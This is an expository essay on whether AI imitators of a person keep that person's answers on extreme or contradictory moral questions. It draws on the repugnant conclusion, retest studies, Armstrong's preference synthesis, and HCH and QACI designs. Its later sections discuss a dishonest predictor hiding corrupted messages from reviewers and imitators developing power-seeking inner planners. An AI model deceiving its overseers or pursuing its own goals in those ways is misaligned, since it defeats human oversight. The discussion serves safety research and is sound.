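# Does an AI trained to imitate a person still answer as that person would on extreme or contradictory value questions?

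## What it means for an imitator to stay faithful to a person

Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, rely on a human imitator. This is a model trained or prompted to produce the outputs a human would. The person or group it copies is the template. The imitator has to answer questions that the template has never faced. Some are extreme value questions, about what is good or right in cases far outside ordinary experience. Others expose a value contradiction, a set of judgments that one person holds but that cannot all be true. It is an open question whether the imitator's answers in such cases are still the template's answers. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, so the evidence comes from psychology, learning theory, arguments among alignment researchers, and comparisons of language models with people on easier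 questions.

Fidelity, in what follows, means how closely the imitator's answers match the template's, whether or not those answers are any good.

### How a model learns to imitate

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Developers record the situations a person met and what the person did in each, then train a model to predict the action from the situation. If the person answers written questions, the model reads a question and assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its loss on a recorded answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. Over many records the average loss comes to the randomness in the person's own answers, which training cannot change, plus a second term, the KL divergence:

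$D_{KL}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta)=\sum_a p_H(a|x)\,\ln\frac{p_H(a|x)}{p_\theta(a|x)}$

Here $x$ is the question, $a$ runs over the possible answers, and $p_H$ and $p_\theta$ are the human's and the model's distributions of answers. The quantity is measured in nats. Training pushes its average towards zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose a person is asked the same yes-or-no question many times and says yes 90% of the time. A model that puts 80% on yes has a KL divergence of about 0.037 nats. A model that puts 99.9% on yes has a divergence of about 0.37, ten times worse, even though both models favour yes, as the person does. The the second model does worse because it puts only 0.1% on no, which the person says 10% of the time.

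The training loss is an average over the questions in the training data. An off-distribution question, one unlike any of those, adds nothing to the loss, so a low training loss does not directly limit how the model answers it.

An exact copy of a person would reproduce whatever goes on in their head, so it would answer any question as they would, familiar or not. Nobody can build one; it appears in arguments as an ideal. A trained imitator differs mainly in that it learns only from records of the person, and many different internal procedures can fit those records but give different answers to questions the records don't cover. A prompted imitator is even further from an exact copy. It is a general language model given a description of the person, an interview transcript, or past survey answers. Researchers call it a digital twin when the prompt has enough detail about one individual. But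 the model was trained to predict text by a vast number of other people, and usually then to behave as a helpful assistant. When the prompt doesn't cover a question, the model has to answer from what it learned from other people's text or from its assistant training.

### Why put hard value questions to an imitator at all

Nobody has written down a formula for human values that they would trust a powerful optimiser to maximise, but people can judge cases without being able to state the rule they are using. An imitator could make that ability available at any hour, in many copies and at high speed. Some researchers hope it would also inherit human caution, though whether a slightly inaccurate imitator would do so is disputed. People would most need such an imitator for questions on which no human judgment has been recorded.

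The best-known design is HCH. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is useful if Hugh splits any question that is too hard for him, sends the pieces to copies, and combines their answers. Christiano offered it as the best way he knew to make "a human's enlightened judgment" precise, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. In a comment under the post, he guessed that ten levels of copies, each with a day to think and ten sub-questions to ask, might start without calculus and work out general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of one person's thinking, divided among copies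 that each think for at most a day.

HCH requires perfect copies of a person. HCHᴾ, the version one could try to build, replaces the copies with a prediction algorithm P. Its output is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, so every node in the tree is an imitator that reads the output of other imitators. Christiano said it was unclear whether such a system would still reflect the person's judgment. He also thought that if Hugh, the person being imitated, were more guarded, the system would be less capable but more likely to reflect his interests.

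QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, typically works through a chain of days. Leake and Persson, of the alignment group Orthogonal, have formalized it mathematically. A real person sits at a computer, receives a large file of random data, thinks for a day, and sends back a text file. The random data serves as a coordinate, distinctive enough that an AI could use it to locate this person and this day in the history of the world. The AI's goal is defined in terms of what the person would have sent back if the file had contained something else, such as a request for a way to score the AI's possible actions. The counterfactual person can reply with a finished scoring rule or with notes for another counterfactual day, on which the same person starts afresh with only those notes. The AI has to estimate these counterfactual days because they never happen.

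QACI therefore does not require behavioural cloning, but it faces the same difficulty of correctly determining how a person would answer a question nobody asked them. There may also be no single right answer for an imitator to be faithful to. A commenter on the HCH post, cousin_it, noted that the definition might have many solutions, including one in which the machine returns a message that persuades whoever reads it to return the same message. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, specifying the human does not determine a unique HCH.

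### A person with inconsistent views about population

The example used throughout comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made it a central problem of population ethics. This version follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*. The numbers are invented, as is the template, a person named Ruth.

World A contains ten billion people, each with a welfare of 100. World A+ contains the same ten billion at 100 and another ten billion at 80, whose lives are well worth living and whose existence does not make the first group worse off. Ruth agrees that A+ is not worse than A. World B contains twenty billion people, each at 92. Ruth agrees that B is better than A+, because everyone is equal and the average is higher than the 90 in A+. She also accepts that "better than" is transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better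 than Z, then X is better than Z), so B is better than A.

We can repeat the argument with B in place of A, keeping the proportions. After 56 rounds we reach a world, Z, with a population of about 7 × 10²⁶, where everyone's welfare is a little under 1 and their lives are barely worth living. Everything Ruth has agreed to implies the repugnant conclusion that Z is better than A, which she rejects.

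Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, sets out the commitments as four claims that nobody can consistently hold together: the principle behind the step to A+, the principle behind the step to B, transitivity, and the denial of the repugnant conclusion. Listing transitivity is useful because people tend to rely on it without noticing that they believe it. There is arguably a fifth commitment, that any two populations can be ranked against each other, since only then does "not worse than" amount to "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument assumes this comparability.

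Ruth could reject one of the steps. If only average welfare matters, A+ is worse than A and the argument fails at its first step. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this view also implies that a world with one person in constant torture is worse than a world with millions of people whose torture is very slightly milder. Or she could say that enough of the best things in life outweighs any quantity of the lesser ones, so that some later step fails. Parfit (2016) tried to defend a strong view of this kind in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* But life can get worse by tiny degrees, so this view implies that there are two almost identical kinds of day such that enough days of the better kind outweigh any number of the other.

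She could instead give up transitivity, which blocks the inference and lets her keep every local judgment. But someone whose preferences run in a circle may pay for each trade around the circle and end up where she began. She would also have no answer to what she ought to choose when every option has a better one. Or she could accept that Z is better, as the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö does, partly because nobody can picture such numbers and partly because a life barely worth living may not be very different from a normal privileged one.

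Ruth may also keep all her judgments and admit that they conflict. She would not be the only one, since the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory of population ethics can meet certain sets of plausible-looking conditions together. Practical Ethics, a blog at the University of Oxford, discusses a similar argument in which each world is a hundred times larger than the last and its people have 99.9% of the quality of life. She could take a halfway position and hold that each step is only 99% determinately true, in which case a long enough chain of steps might give the conclusion very little support.

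Philosophers disagree about which exit to take, so the only standard for judging an imitator of Ruth is how Ruth herself would answer. A language model trained on this literature can fluently produce any of the exits, but Ruth may never have heard of most of them.

### What can match, and what can fail to

The most obvious thing to compare is the verdict. Is Z better than A? Ruth says no, the imitator says no, and they match.

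But Ruth does not give the same verdict every time, so faithfulness also depends on matching the spread of her verdicts when she is asked the same question repeatedly. The argument from A to Z contains 112 separate judgments, two per round. Suppose Ruth accepts any one of them 99 times in 100 and the imitator accepts it 97 times in 100, each independently of the others. Hardly anyone could tell them apart on a single question. Yet Ruth would accept all 112 on about 32% of attempts, and the imitator on about 3%. In Leake and Persson's formalism, a counterfactual query returns a distribution over possible answers. One can then collapse it to the likeliest answer, but this discards the spread.

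Reasons are a separate matter again. Two imitators may both deny that B is better than A, one because it goes by averages and the other because it ranks the best things in life above everything else. Ask them about the two torture worlds and they may well part company. So a reason has consequences for further cases, and those consequences give a way of testing it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, built a test on this idea. A model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly leads a reader to expect that it will also say penguins can fly, and the test is whether such expectations come true. Their starting point was that language models learn to imitate the way humans explain human decisions, which leaves open whether the explanations fit the models' own decisions. An imitator of Ruth could therefore reproduce her reasons word for word while something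 else produced its verdicts. (Ruth's stated reasons may not predict her verdicts either. A faithful imitator would then reproduce that mismatch too, in the same places.)

The last comparison is between the values the person and the imitator hold after reflection, meaning reasoning over many steps in which a person or a model may revise its own value judgments. Ruth lives with the conflict today, but after a month of reading the literature she might give up transitivity. HCH and QACI both aim at something like the values she would hold after reflection, so this comparison matters most to their designers. It is also the hardest to carry out. The result depends on how she reflects, too. She might end up with different values after a month of reading, a month of arguing with friends, or a process in which a billion one-day copies of her pass notes. A claim that the imitator matches her on reflection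 therefore means little until someone specifies which of these outcomes is the target.

An imitator that matches a person on one of these may not match them on the others. It could match Ruth's verdicts and the spread of her answers on every question anyone has asked her, and still revise its views in a direction she never would.

### How much difference counts as divergence

If Ruth contradicts herself from one month to the next, an imitator that contradicts her equally often has not obviously failed. Divergence therefore means a difference between imitator and template larger than the template's own variation from one occasion to the next. To measure it, researchers need her test-retest reliability, which is how well her answers match her own answers on a later occasion. (How far real people shift on such questions is the subject of the next section.)

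In a hypothetical test, Ruth answers 100 everyday moral questions and 100 extreme ones in March, then answers them all again in June. The imitator answers them once, and researchers score its answers against her March answers.

| Questions | Ruth in June agrees with Ruth in March | Imitator agrees with Ruth in March | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95% | 85% | 0.89 |
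| Extreme | 60% | 58% | 0.97 |

The imitator matches Ruth's answers well on everyday questions but much less often on extreme ones, because Ruth's own answers are much less consistent on extreme questions. On everyday questions, the imitator agrees with Ruth ten points less than she agrees with herself. On extreme questions the gap is two points, which could easily be chance with only 100 questions.

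This correction produces a ratio of agreement rates, which is a reasonable test of verdicts but can reward an imitator for getting the spread of a person's answers wrong. Suppose that on some question Ruth says yes 70% of the time, at random. Her answers on two occasions then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An imitator that copies her distribution perfectly also agrees with her 58% of the time, so its ratio is 1. An imitator that always says yes agrees with her 70% of the time, so its ratio is 1.21. KL divergence, however, is zero for the first imitator and infinite for the second, because the second gives zero probability to an answer Ruth often gives.

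The retest figure also mixes two kinds of change. Ruth may waver between answers, or she may have changed her mind for good in April. In the second case, an imitator trained on her March answers faithfully reproduces views she no longer holds, and whoever uses it has to decide whether they want her March views or her current ones.

### A better answer is still a divergence

Suppose the imitator responds to Ruth's contradiction with a careful argument for accepting the repugnant conclusion, and philosophers judge it better than anything Ruth has said on the subject. If Ruth would have shrugged and kept her conflicting views, the imitator has still diverged from her. Similarly, if she rejects Z only because she cannot picture 10²⁶ people, a faithful imitator also rejects it and repeats what may be a mistake.

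Sometimes it is right to want only good answers from a model, whether or not they are faithful to the person. But anyone who prefers the imitator's answer to Ruth's needs some standard by which it is better, and researchers turned to imitation because nobody could supply that standard in a form they trusted. Christiano's hopes for HCH depend on the human being suitably prudent and wise. The quality of the method comes from the choice of person to imitate, and a model that improves on that person has brought in values from somewhere else.

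A wiser answer would count as faithful only if Ruth herself would come to accept it after the kind of reflection the designers had specified in advance. If she would accept Z after such reflection, an imitator that accepts Z differs from her present verdict but matches her reflective one. Showing this requires evidence about where Ruth's reflection would lead. The persuasiveness of the imitator's argument is not such evidence, because an argument can persuade philosophers, or even Ruth when she reads it, without being one she would have reached.

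## How people themselves answer extreme and contradictory value questions

Ruth and her retest figures are invented, but real people may also answer a hard moral question differently from week to week, or depending on the question that came before it. If they do, a model may have no single human answer to copy.

### The same question a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five lives by causing one death. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), and did so again 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names in the second round so that fewer people would recognise the stories. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, switching between "should" and "should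 not". These reversals averaged 3.56 points, more than half the scale. 54% of participants reversed themselves on at least one dilemma, so the reversals did not come from just a few careless people.

Whether these people changed their minds or wavered matters for imitation. A view someone has reasoned their way to ought to last, so the researchers brought 241 of the participants back for a third week. Ratings that had shifted between the first two weeks had about three times the odds of shifting again. A single stray answer in the second week would produce this pattern, because it would count as one change from the first week and another when the participant returned to their original answer in the third. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. So most of the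 movement looks like wavering, which a faithful imitator would have to reproduce as a spread of answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong grant that some of the movement may be measurement error, and that people might be steadier when facing a real decision than in an online survey that paid them a dollar.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by features such as years of life gained and number of dependents. In the larger of their two studies, 82 participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in varying order. On three uncontroversial comparisons, people gave the answer they chose most often about 99% of the time. On three controversial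 ones, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. These last figures overstate consistency, because even someone who tossed a coin would score at least 50%. Based on the paper's averages and standard deviations, two answers drawn at random from the same person on a controversial comparison would agree only about 80% to 83% of the time. Accidental clicks probably don't explain this, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

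Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to participants' choices in each session, and models trained on different sessions made significantly different predictions. A model of Ruth trained on Tuesday's answers could therefore differ from one trained on Friday's, even if each had learned its own set of answers perfectly.

These studies only partly support the assumption behind the invented table for Ruth, that people are much less consistent on extreme questions than on everyday ones. Few people have faced a dilemma like whether to kill one stranger to save five, yet the retest correlation for the dilemmas, 0.66, is in the middle of the range reported earlier for agreement with general moral statements (0.46 to 0.82). *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas with the items of two moral questionnaires in a single study and found similar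 stability on three measures. Difficulty seems to affect consistency more than strangeness does, since people in the kidney studies wavered on the comparisons that divided participants, and more so on those they found hard.

By that standard, Ruth might reject Z every time someone asks her, since the verdict comes easily to her, but waver over which of her other judgments to give up.

### When an earlier question changes the answer

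Answers can vary with what came before the question as well as over time. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, opens his post *Our values are underdefined, changeable and manipulable* with a 1950 survey of Americans, in which 36% said communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. The figure was 73% when respondents were first asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. Armstrong thinks most respondents held soft versions of both press freedom and nationalism, and that the first question brought one of the two to mind.

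If the two groups of respondents were comparable, at least 37% of people would have answered differently under the other order. The figure could be as high as 91%, because some people might have moved in the opposite direction and cancelled others out. Percentages from separate groups can't narrow this range or identify which people the order affects. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong criticize earlier research on moral framing for this limitation, since all of it compared different groups. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, they instead tested four kinds of framing effect within the same people.

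Noticing a contradiction can also change people's judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite work by Horne and colleagues in which people sometimes gave up a judgment after realising that it clashed with a principle they endorsed. Other studies they cite found that a strong counter-argument could have the same effect. So questioning Ruth about A, A+, B and Z may itself change her answers by exposing a contradiction she had never noticed.

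### Whether human values work at all in extreme cases

The cases in these experiments were easy to picture. Wei Dai, who writes about alignment on the forum LessWrong, has argued that human values may stop working in cases further from ordinary experience. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, a problem known as distribution shift. He sees no reason to expect human value judgments to do better, since gut instincts also come from a narrow range of cases.

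One of his examples is a computer game in which a species of seemingly sentient creatures has evolved by accident. He asks whether the player may shut it down, whether saving the game first makes this more acceptable, and whether saving still helps if the player never means to resume the game. He also asks whether it matters if a random seed could recreate the same creatures, or if identical copies are already running elsewhere in the galaxy. He adds that refusing to shut anything down isn't a safe default, because if shutting the game down is fine, keeping it running wastes resources that could have created more value.

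One commenter tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the wrong lies in irreversibly destroying a unique store of knowledge and experience. This quickly settles several of the questions. For instance, it permits shutting down a saved game as long as someone might resume it, and it makes identical copies expendable. Wei Dai replied with a universe of two isolated computers, each containing one creature, where one creature can blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The first creature never had access to the second one's knowledge, so the principle seems to permit the explosion. The commenter answered that the principle was never meant to cover every imaginable case. Many people probably handle such questions by extending a principle that works in familiar cases, and stop applying it when it gives a terrible result. Exactly where they stop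 may be hard to predict from anything they have said before.

Wei Dai used to think that people probably have something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The analogy with machine learning led him to a more pessimistic view, that people may behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations and badly in many of those outside it.

Wei Dai counted moral and philosophical reflection among the safety mechanisms people have. The commenter cousin_it felt the opposite, that reflection leads people astray and low-level instincts are the check on it. Someone with a grand theory of society that requires killing a whole class of people might be stopped by a gut feeling that killing so many is wrong. Wei Dai answered with the example of the computer game, where instinct seems to offer no useful guidance about random seeds and duplicate copies. He later suggested treating instinct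 and explicit reasoning as checks on each other. Another commenter was more hopeful, because people have already used explicit reasoning to cope with environments far from the one in which humans evolved, and should be able to use it to notice when a case is too strange for intuition. Wei Dai replied that reasoning has its own weak points, such as arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong. Instinct and reasoning can also fail together, as when people reason towards what they already want.

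The retest studies can't settle this dispute, because a person can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. But the dispute does affect which of Ruth's answers a designer should want to copy. Her instinct is that Z is terrible, while a chain of reasonable-looking steps leads her to conclude that Z is better than A. If cousin_it is right, the instinct is the better template, and an imitator that reasons for a long time is dangerous even if it reasons exactly as she would. If Wei Dai is right, her instincts are least reliable about worlds as crowded as Z.

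### Armstrong's scheme for resolving one person's contradictions

Stuart Armstrong has tried to specify how an AI could turn one person's conflicting values into a single consistent ranking. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he called human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and said that only the last was really hard to deal with. A new situation never quite matches an old one. When an elected leader starts to act like a tyrant, people can see this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as ordinary democratic politics, which they should tolerate until the next election. They may have no existing preference about a case that is partly both.

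His scheme begins with partial preferences. These are comparisons that a person makes inside a small mental model, such as "I'd rather see this film with a friend than alone", which leaves out nearly everything else in the world. Armstrong looks for them in people's mental models because he had co-written a proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what an irrational agent wants. The same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes. (An imitator that only predicts Ruth's answers can ignore this problem, but anyone who wants to know which of her answers are mistakes has to face it.)

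Armstrong's post *One-step hypothetical preferences* proposes asking what a person would think if they were presented with a problem they had never considered. He expects the answers to vary with the phrasing and timing of the question, and so to contradict each other more than answers to ordinary questions do.

People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. *Learning (meta-)preferences* illustrates them with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie rather than blueberry, learns that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Many people would prefer not to choose this way. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake also lets an option she doesn't take affect her choice, and most people would approve. So people can have preferences about their meta-preferences too, though in this post Armstrong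 stops one level above that because continuing forever might not converge.

The AI then adds everything up. In simplified form, the score of a world $x$ is

$$U(x)=\sum_i \max\Big(0,\; w_i+\sum_j w_j\,e_{ji}\Big)\,u_i(x)$$

Here $u_i(x)$ is how well world $x$ does by preference $i$, and $w_i$ is how strongly the person holds that preference. The number $e_{ji}$, between −1 and 1, is how far meta-preference $j$ endorses or rejects preference $i$. Suppose Ruth cares about total welfare with a weight of 3 and objects to a world of drab lives with a weight of 5. If Z does one point better than A by the first preference and one point worse by the second, A wins by 5 to 3. Suppose she also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 4, that her inability to picture huge numbers should not affect her judgments, and that it fully rejects her objection to Z ($e_{ji} = -1$). The weight of the objection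 then falls from 5 to 1, and Z wins by 3 to 1.

Armstrong prefers this untidy sum to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together. In the interview he argued that a very simple set of preferences reaches equilibrium easily, so pushing for coherence can discard much of what a person cares about. He admits that the sum works less well for some people, such as those defenders of total utilitarianism (the view that only total welfare matters) who would much rather have it pure than mixed with even 0.01% of something else. In the comments on *A theory of human values*, Wei Dai objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences. An AI imitating Ruth can't do that, because it has to copy her bad meta-preferences too.

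The scheme also has to handle preferences that the person hasn't formed yet. Armstrong's example is someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will turn against it if they first hear it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, and favour it if they first hear that efficient people use it to optimise their bodies. He proposes averaging over the futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence from the AI. But if a value is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 10, the AI will act on a weight of 5, which the person will never hold.

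### Ruth hears the same arguments in two orders

*Humans are not agents*, also by Armstrong, describes a person who does not want to live past a hundred but who will, in any given year, want to live to the next. An AI arranging this person's diary has to schedule a meeting with one of two philosophers, one who favours long-term preferences and one who favours short-term ones. The person will be convinced by whichever philosopher they meet first and will keep that view, whoever they meet later. The AI is supposed to serve the person's preferences, but its choice of meeting determines what those preferences will be.

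A commenter asked why the AI couldn't tell the person about this and let them judge again. One reply was that most people don't have preferences beyond about the second level, so they would have no basis for judging. And the AI would still have to decide when and how to tell them.

The same thing can happen to Ruth. Suppose her commitments start with the strengths in the second column of the table below. Each time she defends one in discussion, its strength rises by 2. When she notices that they conflict, she gives up the weakest. The numbers and the rule are made up, but Armstrong similarly writes that a loosely held value can become a core part of someone's identity if others attack it.

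| Ruth's claim | At the start | Steps discussed first | Z discussed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step from A towards Z is acceptable | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| "Better than" is transitive | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Z is worse than A | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| What she gives up | – | Her rejection of Z | One of the steps |

In the first order, a friend takes Ruth from A to A+ and then to B. She defends each step and transitivity. The friend describes Z only after that. Her rejection of Z is now the weakest of the three claims, so she gives it up and decides that she recoiled only because nobody can imagine 7 × 10²⁶ people. Later someone tells her that no number of drab lives could make up for the loss of the best things in life. She asks him which step is bad. He can't point to one that looks bad, and she keeps her view.

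In the second order, the friend first describes only Z. Ruth recoils, and when he presses her, she explains that Z has lost everything that makes a life wonderful, and that adding more people with barely tolerable lives won't bring it back. When she then hears the steps that lead to Z, she trusts them less than her judgment of Z itself. She concludes that one of the steps must be wrong, even if she can't find it and the worlds on either side of it are almost identical. When someone later tells her that people are bad at imagining large numbers, she says that may be true, but she objects to what those lives lack, however many there are.

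Both versions of Ruth end up with internally consistent views. They have heard much the same arguments, and each can answer the other. Yet they disagree about Z, and nothing in Ruth's original views makes one version more authentic than the other.

It is unclear how often this happens to real people. The 1950 survey makes it plausible that order matters, but the Americans in it answered only two quick questions, and their answers may have changed within a week. In the retest study, most changes of mind didn't persist, whereas Armstrong assumes that the person in his example never changes again. But nobody argued with the retest participants between sessions, and a view that someone has defended aloud may last longer than an answer marked on a scale. Christiano expects human thinking to converge.

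### What an imitator can be faithful to

If the order of arguments matters, "what would Ruth say about Z?" is an incomplete question. It needs a path, meaning everything that she reads, hears and thinks about before she answers. Write $\pi$ for the path and $\mu(\pi)$ for the probability that she takes it. Her overall chance of giving answer $a$ to question $x$ is then

$$p_H(a|x)=\sum_{\pi}\mu(\pi)\,p_H(a|x,\pi)$$

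Suppose Ruth accepts Z 90% of the time if she discusses the steps first and 10% of the time if she discusses Z first, and that the two paths are equally likely. Overall, she accepts Z half the time. An imitator that ignores the conversation and accepts Z half the time matches this overall figure, with a KL divergence of zero, but its divergence on each path is about 0.37 nats. A faithful imitator has to match her on each path, so the same arguments, in the same order, must sway it as much as they sway her.

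Even if an imitator matches Ruth on every path, her values don't determine how likely each path is, because whoever runs the imitator chooses what it reads first. Such an imitator will accept Z 82% of the time if they put the steps first nine times out of ten, but only 18% of the time if they put Z first that often. Armstrong concludes more generally that making human values precise is not value-free, because someone has to choose among several reasonable ways to do it.

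Fidelity of this kind is also hard to check. Researchers can restart the imitator and try both question orders, but Ruth can't return to how she was before the first conversation. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, supposes that an AI could ask a person one or two questions about a new subject before their attitude changed and tainted the later answers. (A commenter wondered whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones.) Researchers could instead recruit many people like Ruth and question half of them in each order. That would be enough if the imitator is modeled on a group. If it is modeled on one person, this method has the same problem as the 1950 survey, where the percentages show that order changed many answers but not which people's answers changed.

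## The dispute over whether an inexact imitation keeps a person's values

An exact copy of Ruth would respond to every argument, in every order, as she does, so its values are as good or bad as hers. People who disagree about almost everything else in AI alignment accept this. One of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing pessimist about AI. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he criticised Christiano's plan to build something like HCH out of trained imitators, but singled out exact imitation as the interesting idea in it. An AI trained to win a person's approval may find ways of winning it that the person would hate if they understood them, whereas an exact imitation does only what the person would do. Yudkowsky was content to give "the keys to the universe" to a few people, including Christiano,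 and expected them to return the keys later.

Nobody can build an exact copy, though, and Yudkowsky wrote that it wasn't obvious to him how fast the guarantee weakens as the imitation gets worse.

### Three ways to be slightly wrong

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it and see that it works, but it is much harder to see that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Training can reward the visible result but not the absence of hidden functions. An exact copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add any, because the programmer wouldn't. Whether a near-copy would add them depends on how it differs from the programmer, and Yudkowsky considers three possibilities.

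He expected the guarantee to disappear quickly even if the near-copy's output were always numerically close to the person's, since a clever adversary can hide a lot in a tiny change. In words, too, Ruth's verdict on Z and the opposite verdict can differ by a single "not".

Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a near-copy of Christiano if developers somehow knew that its only difference from him was an IQ five points lower. A slightly less intelligent Christiano still wouldn't hide phone signals in a puzzle solver.

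Or the near-copy might pass a Turing test, meaning human judges can't tell it from a human. Passing guarantees nothing about what the judges can't detect, which in his view includes a great many lethal things.

Yudkowsky was asking whether the copy would stay trustworthy. It is harder for the copy to respond to a contradiction in the person's values as that person would. A slightly less intelligent copy of Ruth would mean as well as she does, but it might not notice that her claims conflict, or might not think of the reply that lets her keep rejecting Z. It would then defend different claims than Ruth would and could end up giving up a different one. An ordinary Turing test would not detect this, because sensible people have given every possible response to the argument, and no judge would find any of those responses inhuman.

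### Why a good enough imitator may be out of reach

Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone is harder than outdoing them. For example, a program that beats the Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose play a scholar can't tell from his. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. So an AI that could imitate a person closely enough to keep their goodness would probably be cleverer than any person, and developers would have to trust it before they had a method for making such an AI trustworthy. They could use a weaker AI instead, but it would imitate the person less accurately, and nobody knows how inaccurate an imitation can be before it is no longer guaranteed to keep the person's goodness.

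Rare faults also take a lot of human work to find. Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy of imitators that exchange a quadrillion messages, of which a dishonest predictor needs to corrupt only a billion, so it gives false messages about a millionth of its probability. Each message from a real person then multiplies its odds by only 1 − 10⁻⁶. A million messages lower the odds by a factor of about 2.7, so it takes about seven million to reach 1,000 to 1 against it. If each message takes somebody a day of thinking, that is about 19,000 years of work. (He then doubled the number of messages to allow for predictors that do well by chance.) Christiano guessed that a handful of samples per bad predictor would be enough under plausible assumptions, though he called it a tricky maths problem.

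Yudkowsky's figure is so large because the tests are spread over ordinary messages. If two imitators of Ruth disagree about Z, researchers can ask her about it, but not about what she would think after a month of arguments she never heard.

Even exact copies may not be enough if each sees only part of the problem. Yudkowsky thinks a person's goodness protects only what that person understands, so a bureaucracy of good people can carry out a plan that none of them would approve. Suppose, in Ruth's case, that an HCH-like system gives each of the 112 judgments between A and Z to a separate copy of her who knows nothing about the others. If they all say yes, the copy at the top, who sees only their answers, will conclude that Z is better than A. Ruth herself would refuse to accept that conclusion if she looked at Z, even though every copy imitated her perfectly.

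### Christiano's replies

Christiano called all of these difficulties legitimate. He agreed that a perfect imitation would avoid the problem of hidden extras, but he didn't think one was plausible, and his plan never relied on it. He hoped to use two other tools: oversight by a smarter system that can inspect the imitator's workings and detect when an action has a bad side effect, and methods for finding situations in which an imitator would behave especially badly. He expected the imitators to "mess up all over the place", but he wanted to make sure they weren't working towards some goal of their own, so that being much less clever than a person wouldn't make them dangerous. He said that if someone convinced him that either tool was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

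These tools are meant to catch an imitator that pursues the wrong goal. An imitator that merely mispredicts what Ruth would say isn't pursuing any goal, so it could pass both checks. Such a mistake does little harm if the imitator is summarising a report, but it could do great harm if the imitator is deciding which worlds a powerful AI should bring about.

Yudkowsky also asked what would show that the system's judgment was improving. He compared it to a neural network that plays Go a little better if it runs for longer, but not without limit. Without an outside score, he argued, running the system for even longer produces only whatever opinion it settles on, good or bad. Christiano agreed that his method can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people, even those with only a short time each, to "eventually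 converge to good enough answers to the questions we face".

Christiano gave no evidence for this, and the questions he had in mind may have been more practical than Ruth's. Even if he is right, two people can reach good enough answers that contradict each other. The Ruth who accepted Z and the Ruth who rejected it had both converged. This isn't a problem for Christiano, because he wants good outcomes and doesn't need them to match one person's verdict. But his reply therefore supports the safety of an imitator more than its fidelity.

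### Whether an imitator learns to plan before it learns human limits

Both men were discussing imitators that turn out roughly human. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that an imitator might not turn out that way. People choose actions partly by planning, so a flexible model trained to predict their choices should come to contain something like a planning process, but it won't be exactly the human one. Krueger worried that the model might plan towards non-human goals and seek power to achieve them. A commenter on his post took him to mean that imitation is especially likely to produce such inner planners, because humans are already fairly close to being optimisers.

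Michael Cohen, who had proposed building safe AI by imitating humans, replied that human-like planning towards roughly human goals didn't look much like taking over the world. Krueger answered that he was worried about superhuman planning. Learning methods tend to favour shorter descriptions, and "choose the best action for this goal" is shorter than "choose as a person would, with a person's laziness, habits and blind spots".

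Cohen's answer was that the data would rule out the superhuman planner almost at once. His reasoning is Bayesian. Write $M_1$ for the model that plans without human limits and $M_2$ for the human-like one. After $n$ recorded situations $x_i$ and actions $a_i$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(M_1|D)}{P(M_2|D)}=\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_1(a_i|x_i)}{p_2(a_i|x_i)}$$

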